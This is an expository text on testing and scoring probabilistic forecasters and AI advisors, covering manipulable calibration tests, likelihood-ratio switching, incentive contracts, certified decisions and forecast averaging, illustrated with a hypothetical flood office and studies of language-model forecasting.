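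In the follow-up paper, Kavaler and Smorodinsky replace the final verdict with a running score, which is one advisor's likelihood divided by the sum of both. If the likelihoods are in a ratio of 20 to 1, the advisor with the higher likelihood scores 95.2%. Bayes' rule gives the same probability that this advisor is correct if both were considered equally likely to be correct at the start. The score can be computed from a finite record, and they prove a finite-time guarantee much like Al-Najjar and Weinstein's. They also show that no test can always rank the correct advisor first when all processes are allowed. A test can do so for a restricted set of processes exactly when an endless record would distinguish any two of them with certainty. Constant chances of 50% and 60% meet this condition, but two processes that differ only in the first week do not.

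In the running score, a bad first year can take years to make up, and an advisor that once gave 0% to something that then happened can never recover. The endless version ignores any early stretch in which both advisors gave what happened a positive probability, so an advisor isn't penalized for needing that time to fit its model.

The likelihood ratio does not depend on payoffs. Suppose the true chance of a flood is 12% every week, and one advisor says 9.5% while another says 30%. The first is much closer and will lead by 20 to 1 in about 34 weeks. But the office closes its barrier only when the chance exceeds 10%. Following the first advisor means leaving the barrier open, at an average cost of 1.2 a week, while following the second means closing it, at a cost of 1. An office with a single decision to make should therefore compare what each advisor's forecasts would have cost it, as well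 as their likelihoods.

### When neither advisor is informed

The theorems on identification assume that one advisor knows the true probabilities, which is demanding for any flood model. If none does, the likelihood ratio still puts one advisor ahead, so even a large lead does not show that the leader's probabilities are correct. In the earlier example of rain decided by a fair coin, the forecaster who always says 60% leads the one who always says 10% by 20 to 1 after about six days, although both are wrong.

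Cross-calibration can fail both advisors, but Feinberg and Stewart point out that when no advisor is informed, one who knows the others' strategies can always find a way to pass. At best, then, a test of this kind can guarantee to fail all but one, and they achieve this with a stricter version. The ordinary test counts a frequency on the boundary between two forecast intervals towards both, while the strict test counts it towards only one. Two advisors can then both pass only if they announce the same interval in all but finitely many periods. Ignorant advisors who randomise separately can do this only if their forecasts eventually follow a predictable pattern, and such a pattern is calibrated on only a small set of outcome sequences (again in the topological sense). However, the strict test also rejects some informed advisors, such as one whose true probabilities rise towards a boundary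 without reaching it.

All this fails if the ignorant advisors share their random draws, because they can then act as one. Suppose a test with a deadline passes an informed advisor with 95% probability whatever the other advisor does. Two advisors who both announced the truth would then both pass with a probability of at least 90%. If the two always give identical forecasts, the tester is in effect testing a single advisor, and by Sandroni's theorem there is a randomised method that lets both pass at least 90% of the time while knowing nothing. Two copies of one AI model running with the same random seed would give identical forecasts, so adding a second copy doesn't improve the test.

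### Recommendations that nobody followed

The flood office can score every forecast, because it sees how high the water rises whether or not it closed the barrier. A lender who refuses a loan never learns whether the borrower would have repaid. In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, Babichenko (2026) asks whether an observer can still work out which of two parties, a decision maker or an advisor, knows more. One of them has all the other's information and some of its own. In each round the decision maker acts and the advisor recommends an action. The observer sees both choices but only the payoff of the action taken.

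If both sides choose what they think best, the observer may be unable to tell. Suppose a lender earns 2 by refusing a loan and either 3 or 1 by approving it, so approving is better when the chance of earning 3 is above 50%. One AI decides and a second only recommends. The table adapts Babichenko's example of two situations that produce identical records. Each row covers a third of the loans.

| What the lender sees | Chance of earning 3 if the second AI knows more | Chance of earning 3 if the first AI knows more |
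|---|---|---|
| Both favour refusal | 0% | 40% |
| First refuses, second recommends approval | 80% | 40% |
| Both favour approval | 80% | 80% |

The two situations differ only in the results of refused loans, which nobody sees. In the middle row, following the second AI would earn an average of 2.6 in one situation and 1.8 in the other, instead of 2. The lender cannot learn which situation it is in, however much data of this kind it collects.

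Identification becomes possible when both sides care only about winning the test and choose simultaneously. Babichenko constructs a *scoring test*, which awards points by the same rule in every round and uses the long-run average to decide the winner. With two actions, the decision maker gains the payoff as points if its action matches the recommendation and loses the same amount if it does not. It wins if its average is at least zero. To hold the average at zero, it must randomise, choosing each action with a probability inversely proportional to that action's expected payoff, so it has to know those expected payoffs. An advisor who knows them better can tell when the probabilities are wrong and push the average below zero.

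The test gives the decision maker bad incentives. If one action is worth 9 and the other 1, and both sides know it, the decision maker takes the better action only 10% of the time and earns 1.8 a round on average instead of 9. Babichenko proves that, with two actions, no scoring test that identifies the better-informed side can guarantee more than half of the payoff the decision maker could have achieved, and tossing a coin between the actions already guarantees half.

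A test outside this class avoids most of the loss. It runs the contest only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and gives the decision maker a small reward for good payoffs in all other rounds. The contest takes up 100 of the first 10,000 rounds, and this share shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. The test picks the right side with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes, but it needs a very long record.

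No scoring test works in general when one side sees the other's choice before making its own. A partial exception is the choice between a safe action and a risky one, where a scoring test exists if the advisor speaks first. None exists if the decision maker acts first, because an advisor who knows that a refusal was a mistake cannot prove it. A lender could thus test an AI that recommends before the loan officer decides, but not one that reviews decisions afterwards. Even then, the test gives a better-informed loan officer a perverse incentive. To win, she approves loans she expects to go bad whenever the AI recommended them, since only an approved loan can expose the AI's mistake, and refuses loans they both consider good.

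These results assume contestants who care only about being selected. An AI that recommends what it predicts will pay best is closer to the honest case, in which it may be impossible to tell the two sides apart from the record. Babichenko also assumes that one side knows everything the other knows, but two AI models may each be better on different loans.

Asking for forecasts as well as recommendations removes much of the difficulty. Babichenko suggests that both advisors predict the result of the action taken, and that the observer compare their average squared errors. In the lending example, if the second AI knows more, both AIs put the chance of earning 3 on the approved loans at 80%, and they tie. If the first AI knows more, it says 80% while the second says 60%, and the first soon has the lower average error. After a tie, the lender still doesn't know how good the second AI is on the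 refused loans, and has to let it decide some of them to find out.

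## Tests that limit the harm of adopting a wrong model

The flood office's test can aim to stop only the models that would lead to worse decisions than the fallback, without having to catch every false model. If a new AI's probabilities are wrong but the office still closes the barrier in the same weeks as before, adopting it changes nothing. Sandroni's theorem does not rule out such a test, because it shows that an ignorant advisor can pass a test, but not that the office is worse off when one does.

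In *You won't harm me if you fool me*, Echenique and Shmaya prove that there is a test that a true theory is certain to pass. A false theory passes it only if adopting that theory in place of the decision maker's own would do no substantial harm.

### The test and its guarantee

The decision maker starts with a theory that gives probabilities for all future outcomes. Before her first decision, an advisor gives her another theory, which he may have made up. Each period, she then acts and sees the outcome. Suppose the flood office's own theory is that every week has an 8% chance of a flood, regardless of what happened earlier or what the AI announces. Under that theory, the office should never close the barrier.

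The likelihood ratio gives a test with both properties. The new theory fails if the ratio of its likelihood to the old theory's shrinks to zero as the record grows, and passes otherwise. A true theory passes with probability 1, because the ratio of a wrong rival's likelihood to its own has probability 0 of growing without limit.

A false theory that passes does little harm because its forecasts come to agree with the old theory's. Echenique and Shmaya use Lebesgue's decomposition theorem to separate the outcome sequences on which the ratio shrinks to zero from the rest. Among the rest, any event with zero probability under the new theory also has zero probability under the old one. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that the two theories' forecasts then almost surely converge if the old theory is true. Once both forecasts of a flood next week are near 8%, either theory supports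 leaving the barrier open.

Olszewski and Peski explain in *The principal-agent approach to testing experts* that Echenique and Shmaya calculate expected payoffs with the old theory's probabilities, so harm means what the decision maker would expect to lose if the old theory were correct. Echenique and Shmaya also discount the future, giving each week a fixed fraction of the weight of the week before, and compare payoffs in the limit as that fraction approaches 1, where only the long-run average matters. With a fraction of 0.999, losing 100 units in the first week lowers the weekly average by 0.1, and with 0.9999, by 0.01. Harm is therefore substantial only if it persists, so the guarantee does not cover the loss from a single catastrophic flood, however large.

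An ignorant advisor can still pass. For example, it can submit a theory that gives equal weight to a constant 8% chance of a flood, which is the office's own theory, and a constant 30% chance. Because half the weight is on the office's theory, the likelihood ratio never falls below 1/2. The submitted theory puts the chance of a flood in the first week at 19%, and the office would close the barrier if it believed that forecast. If 8% is right, dry weeks soon pull the forecast below 10%. The office would close the barrier needlessly in about 20 weeks and lose about 4 units, whether it ran the barrier for ten years or a hundred.

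Echenique and Shmaya also study a society of decision makers who start from different theories and each use a test of this kind. With some versions of the test, the society collectively rejects most theories, true or false, while with others it accepts true theories and rejects false ones. The society can reject a true theory even though each member passes it with probability 1, because events with zero probability can still happen. A dart has zero probability of hitting any particular point on a board, yet it always hits some point. Similarly, if the society has a member for every one of a continuum of starting theories, each sequence of outcomes can lead some member to reject the true theory. A finite committee does not have this problem, because the probability that at least one of finitely many zero-probability events happens is still zero.

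Members of a finite committee can still disagree about whether adopting a false theory would help, and each may be right about their own case. Suppose floods come in 8% of weeks and a new model always forecasts 9%. An office that had believed the chance was 30%, and so closed its barrier every week, would save 0.2 a week by adopting the model. For an office that had been using the river-gauge rule, adopting it would raise costs from 0.336 to 0.8 a week.

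### Switching at 20 to 1

Echenique and Shmaya's test gives a result only after an infinite record, so an office that has to act sooner needs a different rule. It can keep to its fallback until the probability the AI gave the observed record is 20 times the probability the old theory gave it, and follow the AI from then on. If the old theory's probabilities are right, the AI has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching that ratio. The expected loss from mistakenly adopting the AI is therefore at most 5% of the largest expected loss from following it over the whole period.

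Under the office's old theory, the worst advice would be to close the barrier every week, which would cost an extra 0.2 units a week, or 104 units over ten years. The expected loss is therefore at most 5.2 units. If the AI were merely useless, with alarms coming at random in 15.2% of weeks, following it would cost an extra 0.03 units a week, and the expected loss over ten years would be less than 1 unit.

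If the AI performs as described, it reaches the required lead in about 37 weeks. The office gives up about 17 units while it waits and saves more than 200 over the rest of the ten years. Requiring a lead of 100 to 1 would lower the bound on the expected loss from 5.2 units to about 1, but it would add about 20 weeks of waiting, during which the office would give up another 9 units if the AI is good. The stricter threshold is worthwhile only if the office thinks the AI is at least twice as likely to be useless as to be good.

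### When both models are wrong

The 5% bound requires the old theory's 8% chance of a flood to be right in every week, including weeks when the AI raises an alarm. An average of 8% across all weeks is not enough.

Suppose the office's fallback is the gauge rule, which forecasts a 28% chance of a flood when the river passes the red mark and 1.1% when it does not. Both figures match the long-run frequencies, but neither the gauge rule nor the AI uses the other's signal. Their likelihoods change at almost the same rate, so the ratio between them drifts by chance. If the two make their errors independently, the ratio has roughly a 70% chance of reaching 20 to 1 in the AI's favor at some point within ten years. The office would then replace its gauge rule with a slightly worse advisor, which would add a loss of 0.016 units a week, or about 8 units over ten years.

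The harm can be much greater. In the earlier example, where the true chance of a flood is 12%, an office that started with the 30% forecast would soon switch to the 9.5% one, leave its barrier open and lose 0.2 units a week, or nearly 100 units over ten years.

A guarantee that doesn't depend on either model has to use the costs the office actually incurs. Olszewski and Peski design contracts that do this. The advisor chooses a grace period, after which the office permanently dismisses the advisor as soon as the average payoff from its advice, minus its fee, falls below the fallback's. The fee covers the advisor's time and includes a small share of the office's gains. The office's long-run average payoff is at least as high as the fallback's for any sequence of outcomes. An informed and patient advisor has a reason to report honestly, and the office keeps nearly all the benefit.

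Losses during the grace period do not affect the long-run average, but the office still bears them. An AI with a grace period of 100 weeks could have the barrier closed for 100 dry weeks, losing the office 100 units. Olszewski and Peski also prove that, at any fixed rate of discounting, no set of contracts can come arbitrarily close to both aims. An advisor with a small share bears little of the damage from bad advice, but a large share takes too much of the gain from the office. When both sides are patient enough, contracts that let the office rehire a dismissed advisor overcome this problem. Methods that keep learning from every outcome also have guarantees for finite records.

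### Paying an advisor to do no harm

*At Least Do No Harm* (Sandroni, 2014) protects the decision maker through the advisor's fee instead of a test. Under the proposed contract, an informed advisor reports honestly, while an uninformed one repeats what the decision maker already believed. The contract needs only one outcome to evaluate the report, so it suits decisions that are too rare to build a track record.

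Joshua Teitelbaum explains the fee in a review for Jotwell, with the example of a company that wants to know how likely the tax authority is to disallow a deduction. The company pays the advisor a fixed amount plus the Brier score of the company's own forecast minus the Brier score of the advisor's. Lower scores are better, so the advisor earns a bonus if its forecast beats the company's and pays a penalty if it does worse.

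Suppose the flood office believes the chance of a flood is 8%, and the advisor knows that it is 39%. The advisor earns an expected bonus of (0.39 − 0.08)², or about 0.096, by reporting 39%, and any other report would earn less. An ignorant advisor could also say 39%, but it would lose 0.096 on average if the true chance were 8%. Every report except 8% risks an expected loss, because the office may be right. An ignorant advisor who judges each report by its worst case will therefore say 8% and collect the fixed amount.

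Teitelbaum considers this focus on the worst case perhaps the strongest assumption in the argument, since it amounts to extreme risk aversion. He still finds it fairly reasonable for a charlatan who knows nothing about the true probabilities. The assumption poorly describes an AI model trained to maximise its average score. Such a model reports its best estimate even when it has little evidence, and if the estimate is overconfident, the office may act on it and lose. The office also pays an ignorant advisor the fixed amount for repeating the office's own opinion.

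*Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016) describes a contract meant to avoid paying ignorant advisors. It pays an advisor according to how its Brier score compares with a rival's, plus a small flat payment. An informed advisor expects to earn at least the flat payment, so it accepts. An ignorant advisor that judges by the worst case has to allow for an informed rival. If it thinks the chance of a flood could be either 8% or 39%, its safest report is 23.5%, which would lose 0.024 on average against a rival who knew the truth. It therefore refuses any contract with a flat payment below 0.024. The proof sets the payment at half the squared distance between the two forecasts, or 0.048, which is too high, because the payment has to be less than a quarter of that squared distance. The contract fails if two ignorant advisors always give the same forecast, because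 their scores are then equal and both collect the flat payment.

### Certified decisions

In *Certified Decisions* (Andrews and Chen 2025, revised October 2026), an analyst recommends an action along with a *certificate*, an upper limit on the action's loss that holds with a stated probability, such as 95%. The certificate covers only the loss from that action, not whether a model's probabilities are correct.

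Suppose the office closes its barrier every week, at a known cost of 1. An analyst studies the AI's record and certifies, with 95% confidence, that following its alarms would cost at most 0.7 a week on average, so the office adopts the AI. This lowers the office's average cost if the certificate is correct, but could raise it to as much as 10 if the certificate is wrong, which happens at most 5% of the time. If the office adopts the AI only when the certified limit is at most 1, its expected weekly cost is therefore at most 1 + 0.05 × 9 = 1.45, or 1.09 with 99% certificates.

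Andrews and Chen state the rule for losses between 0 and 1. If the fallback's loss is *C* and certificates fail with probability at most *α*, the expected loss is at most *C* + *α*(1 − *C*). They calculate this loss with the true probabilities, so the limit holds even if the office's theory is wrong. But the 95% is reliable only if the analyst's statistical assumptions are right for that river. The fallback's loss must also be known. It is known for closing every week, but the loss from never closing depends on how often floods come.

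The guarantee weakens when the worst loss is very large. If an unprotected flood could cost 1,000, the limit on expected loss with 95% certificates would be about 51 a week. For such cases Andrews and Chen propose an *E-certificate*, for which the actual loss divided by the certificate averages at most 1. An office that adopts only when the E-certificate is no higher than the fallback's cost has an expected loss of at most twice that cost, which here would be 2 a week, however bad a flood could be.

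The analyst can produce an ordinary certificate by listing every possibility that the data have not ruled out at the chosen confidence level, then recommending the action with the smallest worst-case loss across those possibilities. Andrews and Chen prove that this method can match or improve on any other certified recommendation.

They apply it to choosing which language model should answer users' queries. Their data come from the August 24, 2026 version of Arena, a leaderboard on which users compare two models' answers. A model that scores 20 points higher than another should win about 53% of their comparisons. The table's last column gives the 95% certificate for the chosen model's shortfall, which is how far its score may fall below the best available model's.

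| Aim | Models compared | Model chosen | Shortfall, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | All 394 | Claude Fable 5 | 20.5 points |
| Quality | 218 non-proprietary | Kimi K3 | 27.3 points |
| Quality after price | All 160 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 15.0 points |
| Quality after price | 87 non-proprietary | GLM 5.3 | 22.5 points |

Andrews and Chen put price and quality on one scale by using the market shares of models on OpenRouter, a service that passes queries to many models. They estimated that users would pay $9.24 more per million tokens for 100 extra points, with a 95% confidence interval from $5.63 to $14.53.

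The choice of model can depend on what the certificate guarantees. Among non-proprietary models, GLM 5.3 has the highest estimated score after accounting for price, but the estimate is imprecise. When Andrews and Chen looked for the model with the highest guaranteed score instead of the smallest guaranteed shortfall, the methods free to pick any model chose Mimo 2.5, whose estimated score is lower but more precise.

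These certificates account only for random error in Arena's scores. Andrews and Chen treated the errors of different models as independent because they lacked the data to do otherwise. The scores measure Arena users' preferences, so a flood office would need a certificate based on flood forecasts.

### Calibration for a particular decision

The flood office only needs to know whether the chance of a flood is above or below 10%. Suppose the AI is badly overconfident. It forecasts a 90% chance with every alarm, although floods follow only 39% of alarms, and a 0.5% chance in other weeks, although the true rate is 2.4%. Its Brier score is then about 0.095, worse than the 0.0736 of the perfectly calibrated advisor who always says 8%. But the office still closes the barrier in the right weeks, so following the AI costs 0.352 a week, as before, against 0.8 for following the other advisor.

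The office can therefore check calibration by separating the weeks when the forecast recommends closing from the weeks when it doesn't. Floods should occur in more than 10% of the first group and fewer than 10% of the second. If both are true, following the forecast costs less than either always closing or never closing.

A year of records is often enough to check the alarms. A typical year has about 8 alarms, 3 of which are followed by a flood. If floods followed only 10% of alarms, the chance that they would follow 3 or more out of 8 would be about 4%. An overconfident AI could pass this check and still mislead an office with different costs. For example, if closing the barrier cost half as much as a flood, the office should close it only when the chance of a flood exceeded 50%. A false forecast of 90% would lead the office to close the barrier when the true chance was 39%.

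*Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, points out that even well-calibrated forecasts may not be enough for someone who knows more than the model. Suppose the AI correctly forecasts a 39% chance of a flood for alarm weeks as a whole, but in half of those weeks the office's staff know that a dam upstream is holding back water. The chance of a flood is 5% in that half and 73% in the other. When the dam is holding back water, leaving the barrier open has an expected cost of 0.5 and closing it costs 1, but staff who rely on the forecast alone will still close it.

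## Averaging and weighting forecasts

So far the flood office has followed one advisor at a time. It can also combine several forecasts into one, most simply by averaging them. In 1906 Francis Galton looked at 787 guesses of an ox's weight at a competition and found that their average was very close to its actual weight. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, credit a 1969 paper by John Bates and Clive Granger with popularizing the idea among forecasters. Bates and Granger asked how much weight each forecast should get.

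### What averaging guarantees

Suppose one advisor puts the chance of a flood at 10% and another puts it at 50%, so their average is 30%. The table gives the squared errors.

| Outcome | Advisor at 10% | Advisor at 50% | Mean of the two scores | Score of the 30% average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| No flood | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The average forecast scores 0.04 better than the mean of the two scores, whatever happens. That 0.04 is the square of 20 percentage points, the distance of each forecast from the average. For any number of forecasts *pᵢ* with average *p̄*, and any outcome *y*,

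(*p̄* − *y*)² = mean of (*pᵢ* − *y*)² − mean of (*pᵢ* − *p̄*)².

The last term is never negative, so the average forecast never scores worse than the individual forecasts do on average. This follows from algebra alone, so it holds even if the forecasts are uninformed or copied from one another. If all the forecasts are the same, the last term is zero and averaging does not improve the score.

The guarantee covers only the comparison with an advisor picked at random, so the average can still do worse than the best advisor. In each row of the table, one of the two advisors beats the average. On any single yes-or-no question, at least one advisor does as well as the average or better, because the outcome lies at one end of the scale. The average can beat every advisor only over multiple questions, and only if different advisors come closest on different ones. For example, if the two advisors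 swap forecasts the next week and both weeks are dry, each advisor has a mean score of 0.13, while the average forecast still scores 0.09.

### A better score can cost more

The inequality is about squared error, but the office's losses come from floods and closures. Suppose the office averages the forecasts of its AI and its river-gauge rule, and their errors are independent.

| Alarms | Share of weeks | AI | Gauge rule | Average | True chance of a flood |
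|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 7.2% | 39% | 28% | 34% | 75% |
| Gauge only | 18.4% | 2.4% | 28% | 15% | 9.8% |
| AI only | 8.0% | 39% | 1.1% | 20% | 7.5% |
| Neither | 66.4% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 1.7% | 0.3% |

The average has a Brier score of 0.052, better than the AI's 0.056 and the gauge rule's 0.060. But the average exceeds 10% whenever either alarm sounds, so the office would close the barrier in about a third of all weeks. That would cost 0.356 a week, more than following the AI alone (0.352) or the gauge rule alone (0.336). Closing only when both alarms sound would cost 0.332.

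Averaging goes wrong here because two independent alarms are much stronger evidence than one, but the average of two forecasts can never exceed the higher one. The right calculation multiplies the odds from the two forecasts and divides by the odds of a flood in an ordinary week. When both alarms sound, the odds are 0.65 × 0.39 / 0.087, or about 2.9 to 1, a 75% chance. The formula requires a known base rate and independent signals, and it would badly overstate the risk if both alarms relied on the same faulty sensor.

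### The best weights for two forecasts

Bates and Granger worked with forecasts of a quantity, such as the river's peak height. Suppose two forecasts are unbiased, their errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and the errors have correlation ρ. If the first forecast gets weight *w* and the second gets 1 − *w*, the variance of the combined error is

*w*²σ₁² + (1 − *w*)²σ₂² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρσ₁σ₂.

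The weight that makes this smallest is

*w\** = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

If two forecasts have errors with standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.2, the optimal weight on the better forecast is (1.44 − 0.24) / (2.44 − 0.48) = 0.61. The combined error has a variance of 0.705, compared with 1 for the better forecast alone. Equal weights give a variance of (1 + 1.44 + 0.48) / 4 = 0.73. Averaging therefore achieves more than 90% of the possible reduction in variance without requiring the standard deviations or the correlation.

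Equal weights work less well when the forecasts differ more in quality or when their errors are more correlated. The table shows how low the correlation must be for a simple average to beat the better forecast, whose errors have a standard deviation of 1.

| Standard deviation of the worse forecast's errors | The average wins if the correlation is below |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 |
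| 2.0 | −0.25 |

The best weights, by contrast, never do worse than the better forecast, because the other one can have a weight of zero. A weight can also be negative. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives weights of 1.29 and −0.29. The negative weight cancels part of the error the two forecasts share.

The same method works for any number of forecasts, but it needs the standard deviation of each advisor's errors and the correlation between the errors of every pair. For 12 advisors, the office has to estimate 78 numbers from its records.

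### The forecast combination puzzle

In practice, estimated weights often do worse than a simple average. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004, after combining forecasts of output growth in seven developed countries. Wang and colleagues give a later example from the M4 forecasting competition, where an equal-weight combination came third on yearly data and the median of four simple methods came sixth overall.

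Estimation error is the best-studied explanation, and the example above illustrates it. A weight that misses the best value by *d* adds 1.96*d*² to the variance, so an estimated weight does worse than equal weights if it falls below 0.5 or above 0.72. If the errors follow a bell curve and the office estimates the weight by least squares, equal weights are better on average until the record contains about 30 cases. With 10 cases, the estimated weight gives an expected variance of 0.79, compared with 0.73 for equal weights. With 100 cases it gives 0.71, which is less than 3% better than equal weights. With more advisors, the office has more weights to estimate and needs a longer record before estimated weights do better than equal ones.

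Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, add that the usual statistical tests can rarely tell two sets of weights apart. In one of their simulations, the best weight was 0.25, well away from equal weighting. Yet the standard test detected the advantage of estimated weights less than half the time at every sample size under 1,000 observations. A study that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that equal weights are just as good. Their remedy is to fit the forecasting models and the weights together in a single step, which an office that buys forecasts from outside suppliers cannot do.

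Low statistical power explains why tests fail to detect differences, but not why the simple average so often does better. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015) discusses several other causes. If the world changes, weights that fit the old data may be wrong for the new. Researchers also tend to discard poor forecasts before combining the rest, which leaves candidates of similar quality that deserve similar weights. And people may not report the simple average when it does badly.

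Qian and colleagues' own contribution is to separate the aim of matching the best advisor from the aim of beating every advisor with a combination. Matching the best advisor, without knowing in advance which one it is, makes sense when that advisor is already about as good as any combination could be. When the advisors hold different information, a combination can beat them all. Finding the best combination takes much more data than finding the best advisor. With 10 advisors and 100 past cases, the theoretical penalty for estimation is roughly five times as large for the combination (ignoring constants). A method that aims for the best combination when one advisor is already best incurs this larger penalty without any benefit.

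Estimation error and prior screening together seem to explain most of the puzzle, and they also show when to distrust a simple average. Qian and colleagues object to calling the simple average robust, because one poor or redundant forecast can change its performance considerably. In one of their examples, one forecaster uses the correct model and the other always predicts the long-run average. If half of the variation is predictable, averaging the two raises the squared error by 25% compared with following the better one. Duplicates cause a different problem by giving one source extra weight. An office that averages three copies of one AI and one gauge reading effectively gives the AI a weight of 75%.

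### A public forecast hub

From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected predictions from more than 90 research groups and combined them every week into forecasts that health agencies were waiting for. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored 27 models that had regularly forecast deaths in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States*. Only about two-thirds of the models beat a naive baseline, and their accuracy varied widely between places and periods. The combined forecast was the most consistently accurate through October 2021.

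The hub's staff also tested whether to weight teams by their past performance (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022, *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States*). Submissions were sometimes far from the reported data, and teams that did well in one period could do badly in the next, so an equally weighted median was a good choice. Learned weights could help where some teams had consistently forecast well.

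A median protects against a few extreme forecasts, which can pull a mean a long way. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. Each question had an average of about 49 answers from members of the public. The median of these answers had a Brier score of 0.145, which was better than the mean's 0.159.

### Averaging AI forecasts

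Language models give different answers when asked the same question twice, so averaging several answers from one model can improve its forecasts. Alur and colleagues, at the investment firm Bridgewater, built a system that searches the news before forecasting. On 498 ForecastBench questions, averaging ten runs improved the Brier score from 0.1182 for a single run to 0.1140. On a larger set of questions, most of the gain came from the first five runs.

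A language model that read the ten forecasts and wrote its own scored 0.1168, worse than the plain mean. Alur and colleagues found that such models gave too much weight to outlying forecasts. A model that looked for disagreements among the forecasts and ran new searches to settle them scored 0.1125, better than the mean.

The researchers then moved the result further from 50%, because their language models were too cautious. The correction multiplies the logarithm of the odds by about 1.73, which turns 70% into 81%. It brought the score to 0.1076, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.1110 of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The same correction would make the flood office's forecast worse when both of its alarms sound. The average forecast is then 34% and the true chance is 75%, but the correction would lower the forecast to 24%. For rare events, the correction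 has to move a forecast away from the event's usual frequency instead of from 50%.

Averaging repeated runs of one system removes random variation but keeps the errors the runs share. Averaging different models might remove some of those shared errors too. In an early test that Igor Douven recounts in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), the median forecast of 12 language models was statistically indistinguishable from the forecast of a crowd of 925 people. The test had only 31 questions, so it could have missed a sizeable difference.

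In a later tournament, the best single model did better than a combination of the top three. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, chose 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons, and predicted which would raise more. The best model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the final one. Combining the top three models gave about 0.69, less than any of the three achieved alone. The averaging inequality doesn't rule this out, because it applies to squared errors, not rankings. Adding the best human investor to the best model lowered the correlation to 0.67. One pair of models reached 0.77, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

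Csaszar and colleagues conclude that choosing the best model beats simple averaging on this task, but an investor would have had to choose before the results were known. The top score among 20 models tested on 30 projects is partly luck, and the differences among the top models were too small to be significant. When the researchers repeated the test with 26 other projects, the models' performance rankings in the two tests correlated at only about 0.54. The evidence against including the human investors in the average is stronger, because their correlations with the outcome were between 0.04 and 0.45. When the models and investors differ that much in accuracy, weighting them equally mostly dilutes the better forecast.

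*FORECASTGYM* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) compared four models that read identical search results about 144 questions from prediction markets. On their last forecasts before each event, the models had Brier scores of 0.217, 0.218, 0.220 and 0.244, where lower is better. Their mean forecast scored 0.219 and their median 0.215, so combining the forecasts did about as well as picking the best model in hindsight.

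The gain was small because the models made similar forecasts. The four scores average 0.225, only about 0.006 more than the score of the mean forecast. By the averaging formula, that difference is the mean squared distance of the models' forecasts from their average, so they typically lay within about 8 percentage points of it. Still, someone choosing one of the four without a track record might have picked the model that scored 0.244. Averaging all four would have removed that risk with almost no drawback.

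### Learned weights for AI models

The evidence for estimated weights is better when there are many outcomes to learn from. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether two weaker models could match a stronger one. They took 70 models' forecasts from ForecastBench and formed 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 shared questions. In each group, they used half of the questions to learn weights for every pair of weaker models and the other half to test those weights.

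| Result | Learned weights | Simple mean |
|---|---|---|
| Groups where some weaker pair matched or beat the strongest model | 11 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Share of all 1,121 pairs that did so | 28% | 6% |
| Share of all pairs that came within 5% of the strongest model's score | 65% | 31% |

The figures for whole groups overstate what a user could expect, because Peng and colleagues identified the successful pair from its test score. A user has to choose a pair beforehand, and the success rate for a randomly chosen pair was closer to 28%. However, the strongest model was also identified in hindsight, so the pairs were compared with a stronger model than a user could count on choosing.

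Part of the gain comes from correcting the overall level of the models' forecasts rather than combining them, which was possible because the two weights did not have to add up to 1. In one group's best pair, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a weight of 0.45 and Mistral Large had 0.23, so two forecasts of 90% produced a combined forecast of 61%. In the five groups where Peng and colleagues found the largest gains, the best pair's weights added up to between 0.66 and 0.79. In the two groups that included models from 2026, they added up to slightly more than 1.

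As a check, the researchers corrected single weaker models without combining them. The best corrected model matched the strongest model in 7 of the 16 groups but matched the best pair in only 2, so combining models seems to improve results beyond what correction achieves alone. A tougher test would have corrected the strongest model as well.

The random split also makes learning the weights easier than it would be in practice. The training and test questions came from the same period, so the weights were not tested against the kind of change that caused problems for the COVID-19 hub. Larger groups brought little further benefit. The method succeeded in 12 groups with three weaker models, and in 11 with four or five.

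Which models go into the pool may matter more than how many. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best mix of models for a fixed number of forecasts. Many leading models made very similar predictions on Metaculus forecasting questions, and the best mixes combined accurate models that differed from one another. Grok 4 contributed more than its share because its forecasts were less like the others'. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) also reports that a weaker forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the group's can add more than a stronger one that repeats what the group already has. How often AI models make the same errors, and why, is the main limit on all these methods.

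The odds formula that worked well for the flood office's two alarms also depends on independence. Peng and colleagues tried two versions of it that estimate the base rate from the forecasts themselves. Both matched the strongest model for fewer than 4% of pairs, slightly less often than the simple mean. Forecasts from two language models trained on much the same text are not independent evidence, and the estimated base rate may also have been wrong.

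### Adding an AI to a strong fallback

Someone with access to a prediction market already has a forecast that is hard to beat, and two of these studies reached opposite conclusions about whether blending in AI forecasts improves it. Alur and colleagues found that a blend with about one-third weight on their AI beat the market on 1,610 forecasting questions. Tao and colleagues found that the market alone beat both blends they tried, which gave the models' average forecast weights of 50% and 20%.

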